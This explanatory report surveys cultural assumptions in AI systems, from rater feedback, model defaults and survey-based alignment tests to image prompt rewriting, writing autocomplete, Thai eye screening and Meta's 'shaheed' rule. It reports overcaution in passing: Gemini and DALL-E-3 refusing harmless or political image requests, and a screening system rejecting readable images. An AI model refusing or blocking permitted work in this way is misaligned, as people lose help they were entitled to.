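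Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that developers need to change how they collect labels. They suggest replacing the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a scale of harm, such as 1 to 5, though they have not tested it on these posts. They also want people from the targeted communities to take part in the labeling, with fair pay and mental-health support, because reading abuse of one's own group all day is harmful. An article in Communications of the ACM proposes workshops in which annotators discuss contested cases, and datasets that record several interpretations of the same item. An Akan drum, for example, could be labeled as both a reminder of the slave trade and part of everyday life in Ghana.

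When annotators disagree, discussion can reveal that one of them misread the item, whereas in a vote the misreading would be counted as an opinion. However, a confident speaker may also persuade the others. Recording several interpretations works well for an object such as a drum, but a platform must either delete a post or leave it up, so someone still has to choose whose judgement to follow.

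## Values and defaults that language models learn after pretraining

Just as a moderation team has to decide whose judgement to follow about posts, a chatbot's developers have to decide whose judgement to follow on every subject users might raise. They make many of these decisions after pretraining. A pretrained model can continue a text in many voices, so it will continue a sermon as a sermon and an office email as an office email. Later training gives the model one usual way of answering, which reflects the tastes of whoever decided what a good answer looks like.

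In instruction tuning, developers collect example requests with answers written by people or by other models, and train the model to imitate the answers. If the emails in those answers all open by saying what the sender wants, the model will tend to write emails the same way. In training from human feedback, raters read several answers to one request and choose the best, and developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the language model until its answers score highly on the reward model.

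This can turn a modest majority into a near-universal rule. Suppose a user wants an email asking a colleague for figures, the model is equally likely to write a curt draft or one with a greeting, and 60 percent of raters prefer the curt one. The usual method assumes that the gap between the two rewards is the logarithm of the raters' odds, ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Training then seeks the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started with. If *β* is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

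odds of a curt draft = starting odds × (60/40)^(1/*β*).

With *β* at 1, the model would write the curt draft 60 percent of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred it. With *β* at 0.1, a common setting, the odds of the curt draft rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model would write it 98 percent of the time. Real training only approximates this, but the 40 percent of raters who wanted a greeting may have almost no effect on the result.

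Developers also write rules for a model's behaviour. Raters or another model apply these rules when they judge answers, or developers add them to each conversation as hidden instructions. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) recounts how Google tried to correct an image generator's tendency to depict white men by instructing it to make its pictures diverse. The generator applied the rule everywhere and produced racially diverse Nazi soldiers and female popes, and Google suspended it in February 2024. A vaguer rule, such as "be polite", avoids that kind of mistake but leaves the meaning of "polite" to whoever applies it.

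### Questions that name no country

One way to find a model's defaults is to leave out information and see what the model fills in. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (2026), Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados wrote 1,320 questions about culture, such as what values shape family life, and translated them into 24 languages. Each question didn't specify a place and told the model to choose one. They gave the questions to eight models released in 2024 and 2025, and used another model to record the countries in the answers.

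Depending on the model, between 43 and 78 percent of answers named a country where the language of the question is official. Among answers that named other countries, five models named Japan most often, two named the United States most often, and one named the two equally often. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick named Japan 2,701 times and the United States 1,074 times. Earlier research had mostly found that models leaned towards the United States and Europe.

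To find out when this pattern arises, the researchers compared base models, which have only had pretraining, with tuned versions of the same models. They tested only in English and used a different set of open models. After tuning, the answers concentrated much more on the United States and Japan. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B mentioned more countries than the base version (174 compared with 117), but its mentions were less evenly spread.

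The developers of the OLMo models also published an intermediate version, so the researchers could examine the training stages separately. The table shows how evenly each version spread its answers among countries. A score of 1 would mean that it named every country equally often.

| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
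| Olmo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Most of the drop came with instruction tuning, and later training did little to reverse it. The study does not explain why Japan benefits. Perhaps the people and models that write example answers default to Japan when illustrating a distinctive culture.

The instruction to choose a place also affects the answer. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) examined which country's laws and institutions chatbots assume when a question doesn't name a country. Models committed to one country more often when told to give a single answer, and often left the question open without that instruction. The preference for Japan therefore shows which country a model picks when it has to pick one, not how often it would pick one unasked.

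Questions about proper behaviour produce a different default. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models' answers with survey data from 90 societies. When the researchers left out the society's name, three models gave answers closest to their own answers for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. But these answers were not especially close to Americans' survey answers, so the default was the model's own picture of American norms. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) also found that three models defaulted to the norms of English-speaking countries. Models may default to Japan when a question is plainly about culture, and to American norms when it seems to be only about how people behave.

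Choosing defaults by the user's language would not remove the problem. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* found a stable link between the language of a question and the country whose rules the answer assumed. A Turkish speaker in Berlin who asked in Turkish about a rent increase might therefore get an answer based on Turkish law. Pawar, Arora and colleagues found in *Presumed Cultural Identity* that models also make assumptions about users' culture based on their names.

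Later training can also hide disagreement within a country. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short descriptions of real respondents to the World Values Survey in 12 countries and asked them to answer as those people. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave answers that varied too much, with a standard deviation 1.22 times that of the real answers. Instruction tuning cut the ratio to 0.59, and it stayed between 0.59 and 0.64 through the later stages. Accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, to 51.2 percent, which is below the 52.6 percent from always giving each question's most common answer.

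Training on the survey produced the most accurate model, at 57.9 percent, but its answers varied only half as much as people's answers overall, and only 11 percent as much for Nigeria. A researcher who chose this model for its accuracy would see near agreement on questions that divide Nigerians.

### Who gave the feedback

Most feedback datasets contain little information about the raters, so nobody can check whose preferences a model has learned. To fill this gap, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and asked about their backgrounds and values. The participants then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. At the start of each conversation, the participant rated answers from up to four models on a sliding scale.

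The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. One model fell seven places when the researchers counted only participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among participants in Africa. Some of this movement was chance, because random samples of 100 people also changed the order considerably. In a sample of Americans, even the most popular model had only a 45 percent chance of being a participant's first choice among the answers offered.

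The researchers also simulated small groups choosing one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose the model, the average result for the whole population seemed better than when a representative group of 100 chose it, but non-white participants were worse off. A developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white group.

Participants also wrote their own rules for an AI system, and many asked for factual, professional and harmless answers. On average, they rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers between 86 and 89 out of 100. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their own values at 54 on average, but individual ratings varied widely in both directions. Developers could therefore find broad support for a rule that answers should be factual, but not for a rule about values. The sample was still disproportionately white, Western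 and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

Recruiting more varied raters does not help if they never see the answer they would have preferred. A team mostly from Meta surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests. The researchers had selected three of the answers to express different values, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and their answers matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. The main analysis leaves out cases where people chose the Llama answer, so it may overstate how dissatisfied people are.

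In one of the researchers' examples, a user is struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want to hear that healing takes time. If a model offers raters four versions of the second answer, developers cannot tell from the raters' choices whether anyone wanted the first. On average, only 15 percent of the models' sets of four contained at least one answer with traditional values. The researchers found that standard training methods could not learn such preferences even from PRISM, whose answers came from 21 models.

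The models could write the missing answers. When the researchers asked a single model for four answers that represented diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 percent. They used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) describes another dataset, which records people's own values separately from what they believe most people in their culture value. The distinction matters because a rater asked to represent a country may report a stereotype of it.

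### Taarof

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may say, "Be my guest this time." Thanking him and getting out would be polite in many countries, but in Iran the passenger should insist on paying. The offer is an example of taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people make offers, decline them and insist. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 450 social situations. Taarof is expected in 70 percent of them and out of place in the rest. For instance, an employee should at first decline when the boss offers coffee, but a chief executive who declines a traditional drink that an employee has brought for everyone may seem disrespectful.

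Five language models gave a suitable answer between 34 and 42 percent of the time in situations where taarof was expected, compared with 81.8 percent for native Persian speakers and 42.3 percent for people with no Iranian background. In the other situations, the models scored between 76 and 93 percent. An overall score therefore depends heavily on the share of situations where taarof is expected. That share is about 70 percent on this test, so a model that was right 40 percent of the time with taarof and 90 percent without it would score 55 percent. If the proportions were reversed, the same model would score 75 percent.

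An automatic politeness classifier rated 84.5 percent of Llama 3's answers polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 percent met Persian expectations. A developer who trained a model to satisfy that classifier would reward many of the answers that didn't meet those expectations.

The models seem to have learned more about taarof than their English answers showed. When the researchers translated the situations into Persian, GPT-4o's score rose by 33 points and DeepSeek V3's rose from 36.6 to 68.6 percent. In English, removing the words "in Iran" made almost no difference to the larger models, which suggests they had hardly used that information. A version of Llama 3 trained further on Persian text did no better than the original, but training on 532 examples of good and bad taarof helped. The researchers report an improvement of 21.8 percent from imitating good answers and 42.3 percent from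 learning to prefer good answers to bad ones.

The human comparison had only 11 people in each group, and the expected answers came mostly from academic and cultural references. Native speakers gave other answers almost a fifth of the time, which may reflect differences among Iranians as well as mistakes.

### Measuring cultural alignment with surveys

Most studies of cultural alignment, meaning how closely a model's answers match a population's reported values, rely on questionnaires. The best-known example is Tao and colleagues' comparison, which used ten survey questions to measure each model's distance from each country on the Inglehart-Welzel map. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated it with 12 models:

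1. They told each model that it was a human being, asked the ten questions, and accepted only a number or a choice from a list.
2. They repeated this with ten slightly different descriptions of the human being.
3. They turned the answers into a point on the map, using the same calculation as for countries, and averaged the points.

GPT-4o landed less than half a unit from the average position that Tao and colleagues had found for GPT models. Every model the researchers could place, including those from China, was in the self-expression half of the map.

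The formula used to score cultural alignment can change which country ranks best. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to answer a different questionnaire as an average person from each of 20 countries. The models' answers stayed near the global average for every country. India had the smallest error, but only because Indian values lie near that average. To correct for this, the researchers divided each country's distance from the global average by the models' error for that country, and the United States then ranked first by a wide margin.

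Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind such scores in five models.

- **Stability** means that a model's apparent values stay the same when only the presentation changes. The researchers reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of words. The resulting shifts were often larger than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the standard deviation between countries in the human data.
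- **Extrapolability** means that agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others. When the researchers grouped models and countries using only a few dimensions of culture, the results were close to random.
- **Steerability** means that a prompt can make a model answer consistently from a particular culture's point of view. Even with optimised prompts, the answers were erratic and unlike those of any human population.

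Khan and colleagues also re-examined an earlier finding that models value lives in some countries more than in others. The original test forced models to choose, for example, between saving ten people in the United States and ten in Nigeria. When the researchers allowed indifference as an answer, the main findings did not hold.

Other research helps explain the trouble with steering. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) gave a model profiles of real survey respondents and found that the country's name accounted for almost all the gain in accuracy. Arif and colleagues found that models follow a stated norm whether or not it is true. Stating a false norm lowered the share of correct answers by 32 to 47 percentage points, even when a model had answered correctly from the country's name alone.

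Nguyen and Ahmad measured the noise in survey scores directly. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (*σ*_seed + *σ*_prompt) / *σ*_culture.

Here *σ*_seed is how much the answer varies when a researcher repeats the same prompt, *σ*_prompt is how much it varies across 30 wordings, and *σ*_culture is how much the models' average answers differ from one another. The ratio was above 1, meaning the noise was larger than the difference between models, for 49 of the 117 scorable pairs of model and question. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between some countries. Two models could not be placed on the map because they refused some questions, and one of them did not answer whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable.

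The formula treats the difference between models as the signal, so the ratio would also be high if all the models had nearly the same values. A high ratio therefore doesn't mean that a model could be anywhere on the map. The evidence supports the broad claim that models lean towards self-expression values, but it doesn't support ranking one model as more Japanese or more Brazilian than another.

Judging longer texts avoids the problems of multiple-choice questions but introduces another. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese, many of them stories and news reports about people at work. It picked out cultural details, such as Thanksgiving or coq au vin, and used an automated judge to rate how relevant each was to the three cultures. In all three languages, the details scored highest on average for the culture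 linked to the language of the text, which looks like cultural understanding.

The researchers then trained a classifier to tell which language each detail came from. It was right 99 percent of the time with the original wording, 72 percent after translation into English, and 56 percent after they also masked the names. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. Much of the apparent cultural content was therefore in names and wording, which a model could produce by moving the same story from Chicago to Lyon. But names are part of a culture, so masking them removes some real information. Only 6.6 percent of the stories and reports contained a usable detail.

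### Whether developers can optimise values

Schmer-Galunder, who criticises these methods from an anthropological perspective, argues that they have a more basic problem than unreliable surveys. On this view, work on aligning AI with human values assumes that researchers can infer values from behaviour and express them as numbers, that the numbers capture what matters, and that a system should then maximise them.

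The objection to inferring values from behaviour is that the same act can mean different things. A wink and a twitch can look the same on camera. In taarof, an Iranian custom of politeness, a taxi driver may refuse payment he expects to receive, so a system that took his words literally would get the fare wrong. A rater who picks a curt email may value directness, or may just be in a hurry. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of tests of culture, many of which treat culture as a set of fixed facts or uniform values.

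Schmer-Galunder uses the example of German foresters to question whether the numbers capture what matters. The foresters valued forests by their timber, so they planted trees in regular rows and cleared the undergrowth. Production rose, but generations later the soil was poor and the forests were dying. The case against maximising is that many values have a right amount. Courage, for example, does not mean taking the greatest possible risks, and a model trained to decline as many offers as possible would also turn down the employee's traditional drink.

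Some formalisation is unavoidable, because anyone who trains a system has to express some idea of a good answer as a number that training can raise or lower. Stopping after pretraining would not avoid this, because predicting the next word of web text is also a numerical target, and it favours whoever wrote most of the text. Schmer-Galunder accepts part of this argument, writing that developers optimise because "the mathematics require it" and that optimisation works well where "better" is unambiguous, as with a shorter route. Schmer-Galunder also calls for more appropriate metrics. The taarof experiment shows that turning a local norm into training examples can make a model's answers more suitable.

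But the need for some target does not justify any particular target, or pursuing it as hard as possible. In the email example, the same raters' votes led to curt drafts 60 or 98 percent of the time, depending on a penalty that the developers set. Schmer-Galunder's argument gives developers a reason to examine that choice, but little help in making it. The argument draws on a method that requires one to three years of fieldwork in a community, which Schmer-Galunder acknowledges is impractical here.

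## Product design and the place where a system is used

People rarely use a trained model on its own. A company builds it into a product with hidden instructions, filters and default settings, and people use that product in offices, clinics and homes that the developers may never have visited. Cultural assumptions can enter both when the company designs the product and when people use it, even if the model never changes.

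### Rewriting the user's request

In many current commercial image generators, a language model rewrites the user's request as a longer description, and the image model receives only that description. Someone who types "a lawyer in Finland" probably does not expect this. Users usually cannot turn this step off. Programmers who connect to the system directly can read the rewritten text, but the ordinary websites do not show it.

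Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected these hidden texts from OpenAI's DALL-E-3 and GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Imagen 4. GPT-Image-1.5 gave the Finnish lawyer a dark suit, a briefcase, a street of snow-dusted buildings and a Finnish flag motif. DALL-E-3 added the Sydney Opera House and a koala to "an opposition politician in Australia", and pyramids to "a person doing sports in Egypt".

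The researchers wrote 280 short descriptions of everyday scenes, such as "a living room". They submitted each one in English without a place, and then in 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" written in Italian, for a total of 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. They measured three things in the rewritten versions.

- **Markedness** is how much the rewritten prompt changes when the user names a place. Software converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, so identical texts score 0.
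- **Flattening** is the average of two shares. One is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place. The other is the share of prompts that contain at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words.
- **Stereotyping** has no score. The researchers read the 20 most distinctive words for each place and judged whether they matched familiar stereotypes.

The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom. Finland scored as high as 0.47, and Middle Eastern and North African places scored nearly as high. Most of the places involved a language other than English, which may have raised their scores. But language does not fully explain the differences, because Germany, with prompts in German, scored lower than Australia and India did in English. High markedness is not a fault in itself, since a living room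 in Morocco should look different from one in Ohio.

Swiss and Nordic places scored highest for flattening, so the scores did not split along Western and non-Western lines. Only 15 to 22 percent of the vocabulary the systems added for these places was distinctive, but the ten most distinctive words appeared across 77 to 96 percent of the prompts. A place with shares of 18 and 80 percent would score 0.49. The systems put snow, chalets or the Alps into nearly every Swiss scene, whatever the subject. For China and Romania, they added more distinctive words but mostly kept them to relevant scenes. The words added for Egypt included "pyramid", "sphinx" and "pharaonic", and those for Saudi Arabia included "desert" and "palm".

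A koala in the final picture could still come from the image model's own training. To separate the two causes, Urman and colleagues gave GPT-Image's rewritten prompts and the original ones to two open image models that have no rewriting step. They kept every other setting the same, so any difference between the two sets of pictures would come from the rewriting. Another model then described the pictures. With one of the image models, the word "jack", as in Union Jack, appeared in the descriptions of 12 percent of the British pictures made from the original prompts and 40 percent of those made from the rewritten ones. The word "desert" appeared for none of the Australian pictures made from the original prompts and 14 percent of those made from the rewritten ones.

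This comparison covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. A smaller follow-up covered Switzerland, where rewriting added lederhosen and fondue. India was a partial exception, because the image models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts. Image models also add their own stereotypes. In the three commercial systems, only a third to just under half of the distinctive words in the picture descriptions were also distinctive in the rewritten prompts.

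Filters are another part of the product. DALL-E-3 refused 72 percent of the political prompts about mainland China and 50 percent of those written in Russian about Russia, compared with less than 17 percent of those about English-speaking places. It also refused 66 percent of those about Taiwan, which is a democracy. A teacher in Taipei who wanted a picture for a lesson on elections would often have received no image.

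### Google's Gemini image generator

Product design can also change who appears in generated images. For the prompt "a family", DALL-E-3 drew a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. This avoids treating white families as the norm, although few real families look like the one in the picture. Google's attempt to vary the people in its generated images led to pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers in February 2024.

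Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's account that month in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. He added that Google wanted requests for football players or someone walking a dog to produce a range of people, because its users live all over the world.

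The tuning did not account for requests where showing a range of people is plainly wrong. Raghavan's examples are "a Black teacher in a classroom", "a white veterinarian with a dog", and people in particular cultural or historical settings. The model also became more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless requests. Three weeks after launch, Google switched off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people and promised extensive testing before restoring it. Michigan Public (2024) quotes a note to staff in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also promised "improved launch processes" and stronger evaluations.

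Google had replaced one default, a white person, with another, a mixed group. The new default suits a crowd in central London but not a wedding in a Korean village. Developers can check a historical picture against the record, but no record shows who "someone walking a dog" should be. The model still has to draw somebody, so developers who remove a bad default have to choose another or have the model ask the user.

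### Suggestions while people write

An autocomplete tool affects what people write under their own names. It shows a few grey words ahead of the cursor, which the writer can accept by pressing a key. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment on how such a tool affects writers in India and the United States.

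The researchers recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each wrote three short texts in English about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and a fourth asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly selected participants in each group received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model received the topic and what the person had typed so far, but no other information about the writer.

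The tool's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. It offered Indian suggestions only after the writer had supplied an Indian context. None of the Indian participants wrote about the first public figure it suggested.

To compare styles, the researchers calculated the similarity of essays on the same topic. Average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 when both groups had them. That is an effect size (Cohen's *d*, the difference divided by the typical spread of scores) of 0.44, which is between small and medium. To find out who had moved, they gave the tool to only one side of the comparison:

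| Comparison | Rise in similarity (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Indians with suggestions, Americans without | 0.22 |
| Americans with suggestions, Indians without | 0.12 |

Both groups' writing became more like the other's, and the Indians' writing changed more. A classifier that guessed each writer's country from the essay was right 90.6 percent of the time without suggestions and 83.5 percent with them. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. Always guessing "Indian" would have scored 55 percent, since 36 of the 65 people with suggestions were Indian. The emails mention no festivals or food, so the tool seems to have changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. Grammar correction does not explain the change, because errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

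The suggestions also changed what people wrote about. Without suggestions, Indian writers described Diwali through the worship of the goddess Laxmi and the lighting of earthen lamps. With suggestions, they wrote more about family gatherings, gifts and warmth, which would fit almost any festival. An essay on biryani written without help mentioned the Malabar style and a dates chutney, while one written with suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices".

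With the tool, Indians finished 35 percent faster and Americans 30 percent faster, which is not a significant difference. But Indians took about 53 percent of their text from the tool, compared with 42 percent for Americans, and gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted.

The evidence that writing became specifically more American is weaker than the evidence that everyone's writing became more alike. Essays also became more similar within each country, so part of the change may be a move towards GPT-4o's own style. The comparisons used each essay many times, which makes the results look more certain than a sample of 118 people allows. Some users may want a more American email, such as an engineer in Pune writing to a manager in Chicago, but the product didn't let users choose. Agarwal and colleagues suggest letting people upload samples of their writing so that the tool can follow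 their style.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retina specialists when Google began working with the country's health ministry on screening. Nurses in local clinics photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, whose answer could take weeks. Google's deep learning system, trained on large numbers of labelled images, could grade a photograph within minutes.

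*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports a laboratory test of the system on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The system found 97 percent of the cases that needed a referral, while the programme's human graders found 74 percent. It was slightly worse than the graders at clearing healthy patients. But all the photographs were "gradable", meaning clear enough to assess, so the test did not show what would happen with unclear ones.

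Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 eye images, or 21 percent, as too poor to grade. Only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken, which helps the pupils widen and gives a clearer picture. Elsewhere, nurses took photographs in rooms where other staff needed the lights on. Some rejected pictures were only a little blurred or dark, and nurses said they could easily read them themselves.

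An accuracy score that leaves out rejected images overstates how often a clinic gets a correct grade. If a system rejects 21 percent of the images that nurses submit and correctly grades 95 percent of the rest, it gives a correct grade for only about 75 percent of all submitted images.

The system also had to send each picture over the internet. Uploads could take 60 to 90 seconds while patients queued. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and staff screened 100 people that day instead of 200.

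The developers had set a high standard for image quality to avoid wrong answers, and anyone whose image could not be graded was referred to a specialist. That is cautious when the specialist is nearby, but for many of these patients a referral meant travelling to a distant hospital and losing a day's pay, possibly because a ceiling light had affected the image. One nurse estimated that 40 to 50 percent of patients declined to join the study because they thought they would have to go to the hospital. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part for the same reason.

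A slow connection is a material condition. The cultural assumptions were that a clinic normally has a dark room and that an extra appointment is normally little trouble for a patient. These assumptions have nothing to do with the retina, and no test on stored photographs could have exposed them.

Google later changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral, according to its *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. The system also remained accurate in use. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 Thai patients between December 2018 and March 2020 and found the system 94.7 percent accurate for retinopathy that threatened sight. In that study, 31.5 percent of patients received a referral, some of them still because their images were ungradable.

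### Meta's rule on "shaheed"

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps a list of people and organisations it considers dangerous, such as terrorist groups. For years it removed any post that called someone on the list "shaheed", an Arabic word usually translated as "martyr". Because "martyr" generally expresses approval, Meta classed "shaheed" as praise.

People also use "shaheed" for those who die in accidents, natural disasters or wars, and for victims of terrorist attacks. In some Muslim communities it is a given name. A journalist might use it to report a death without approving of anything the dead person did. Meta normally allowed users to report on, neutrally discuss or condemn people on its list, but it did not apply those exceptions to "shaheed" and did not state this in its public rules. A removal also brought a severe "strike", which moved the user closer to losing their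 account. Meta estimated that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

Both Meta's human reviewers and its classifiers applied the rule. In its *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), Meta explains that it trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions. Where reviewers had followed the rule and removed news reports, a classifier that did the same would have counted as accurate.

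Meta already suspected that the rule was wrong and began a review in 2020, but the people it consulted could not agree on a replacement. In 2023 it referred the question to the Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a trust and which reviews its content decisions. In March 2024 the Board called for an end to the blanket ban, saying that it restricted free expression disproportionately and most affected speakers of Arabic and of languages that have borrowed the word. It advised Meta to remove such posts only if they broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about carrying or using one, or a reference to an attack that is on Meta's list. Even then, the exceptions for reporting, discussion and condemnation would apply.

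Meta could have declined this advice. It had proposed six signals instead of three, so it first tested the shorter list on real posts from the countries where the word is common. It concluded that three signals caught the most harmful material, and in July 2024 it agreed to adopt the change in full. But it refused to publish the accuracy of its classifiers by language or region, which outsiders would need to find a similar problem with another word.

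The ban existed because extremists do use the word to glorify killers, and a reviewer often cannot tell from a single post what its writer meant. CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024) warned that the looser rule could cause serious harm and urged Meta to put more resources into removing posts that glorify violence. However, counterterrorism experts whom the Oversight Board consulted stressed the lack of evidence that calling listed people "shaheed" leads to violence.

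There is little evidence about what the change did. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counted posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views. It found 19.5 percent more of them per day from October 2024 to April 2025 than from March to August 2024. The new rule may account for some of that increase. But Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, in late September 2024, and many people would have used the word about him and others who died in the fighting that autumn. The count also does not separate news reports from praise, so it cannot settle the dispute with CyberWell.

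### The portability trap

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call the mistake that links these cases the portability trap. It is the failure to understand that a technical solution designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. They trace it to the way programmers learn to write code that ignores where people will use it. This habit serves programmers well for tasks such as sorting a list, where the same routine works equally well on surnames and prices. But a system that makes decisions about people depends on its setting in ways that do not appear in the code.

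In the Thai clinics, the part of the system that recognised damaged blood vessels still worked well, because retinas are much the same everywhere. The rule for doubtful images failed because it was safe only where a specialist was a short trip away. Meta's rule depended on the connotations of an English word and failed when Meta applied it to an Arabic one. The method behind the Kenyan insurance model had also been used in other countries first. Gemini's case shows that the same problem can arise without moving a system to another country, since a default that worked for images of dog walkers failed for images of soldiers.

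Developers can separate the parts of a system that depend on the setting from those that do not, and rebuild only the first group for each place. Rebuilding everything would also avoid carrying assumptions from one place to another, but it would delay the use of systems that already work. A country with 200 retina specialists can hardly turn down such a system because engineers developed it elsewhere. The parts that depend on the setting are hard to identify from a distance, because people seldom notice conditions that have always held where they live. A short pilot may reveal more than a long discussion at headquarters.

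### Fairness methods in India

Methods for making systems fair can also rely on conditions specific to the place where they were developed. A developer in the United States might test a lending model by comparing its error rates for Black and white applicants. The test works if the developer knows which groups to compare, has records that describe the applicants reasonably well, and works in a country where a court, regulator or newspaper may take up a complaint. In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) draw on 36 interviews and a study of how Indian organisations were using AI to argue that developers cannot take any of these conditions for granted in India.

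The groups that a bias check needs to cover differ between countries. Caste and religion matter a great deal in India, and a check for racial bias would miss both. The usual proxies for group membership may also fail. An American postcode is often a good indicator of race because housing is segregated, but an Indian one may contain both a slum and a block of luxury flats.

The records also describe individuals less reliably. When Sambasivan and colleagues wrote, about half of Indians had no internet access, and many women shared a phone with their families. A lender that judged a woman by her phone's history might therefore be judging her on her brother's activity. More Indians are online now, but a shared phone would still combine several people's activity in one record.

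Finally, people harmed by a bad decision may have nobody to complain to. Sambasivan and colleagues found that public enthusiasm for AI discouraged questions about it, and that developers held systems for Indian users to lower standards than they would apply in the West. For these reasons, they warn that adapting only the fairness tests could be "window dressing". Their interviews do not show how often Indian systems fail. The contrast with the United States is also one of degree, since many Americans struggle to challenge automated decisions too.

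An imported method can also conflict with India's legal traditions. The Indian constitution allows the state to reserve public jobs and university places for castes that have suffered discrimination. If a developer followed a common American approach and removed every trace of caste from a recruitment model so that it treated all applicants alike, a public employer could not use the model to fill those reserved posts.

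## Reviewing and testing for cultural assumptions before release

Before release, developers can look for cultural assumptions by reviewing their design choices on paper and identifying the assumptions behind each one, or by running the system and checking how its results vary with the person or place. Paper review takes fewer resources and can begin before there is a model to run, but it works only if someone recognises that a belief is not simply a fact.

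Automated job interviews are a good example for both reviewing and testing, because much of what people call a good interview is convention. In Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), the researcher Allison Koenecke says that many Fortune 100 companies use HireVue, a tool that transcribes and scores applicants' recorded answers. HireVue's chief science officer replied that its assessments consider only job-related skills, and not race, age or background. But a developer who believed that answering quickly was a job-related skill could sincerely say the same of a tool that marks people down for pausing.

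### What developers write down

Since 2018 researchers have proposed several standard documents for AI projects. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman data statements for language datasets, and Margaret Mitchell and colleagues model cards. Mark Díaz and colleagues later added CrowdWorkSheets, which cover the work of annotators. Saif Mohammad proposed ethics sheets, which describe a whole task, such as recognising emotions. A team can write an ethics sheet before it chooses any data.

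| Document | What developers record | A question that might expose an assumption in an interview tool |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Why and how they collected a dataset, how they cleaned and labelled it, and which uses they advise against | Which countries and jobs did the recorded interviews come from? |
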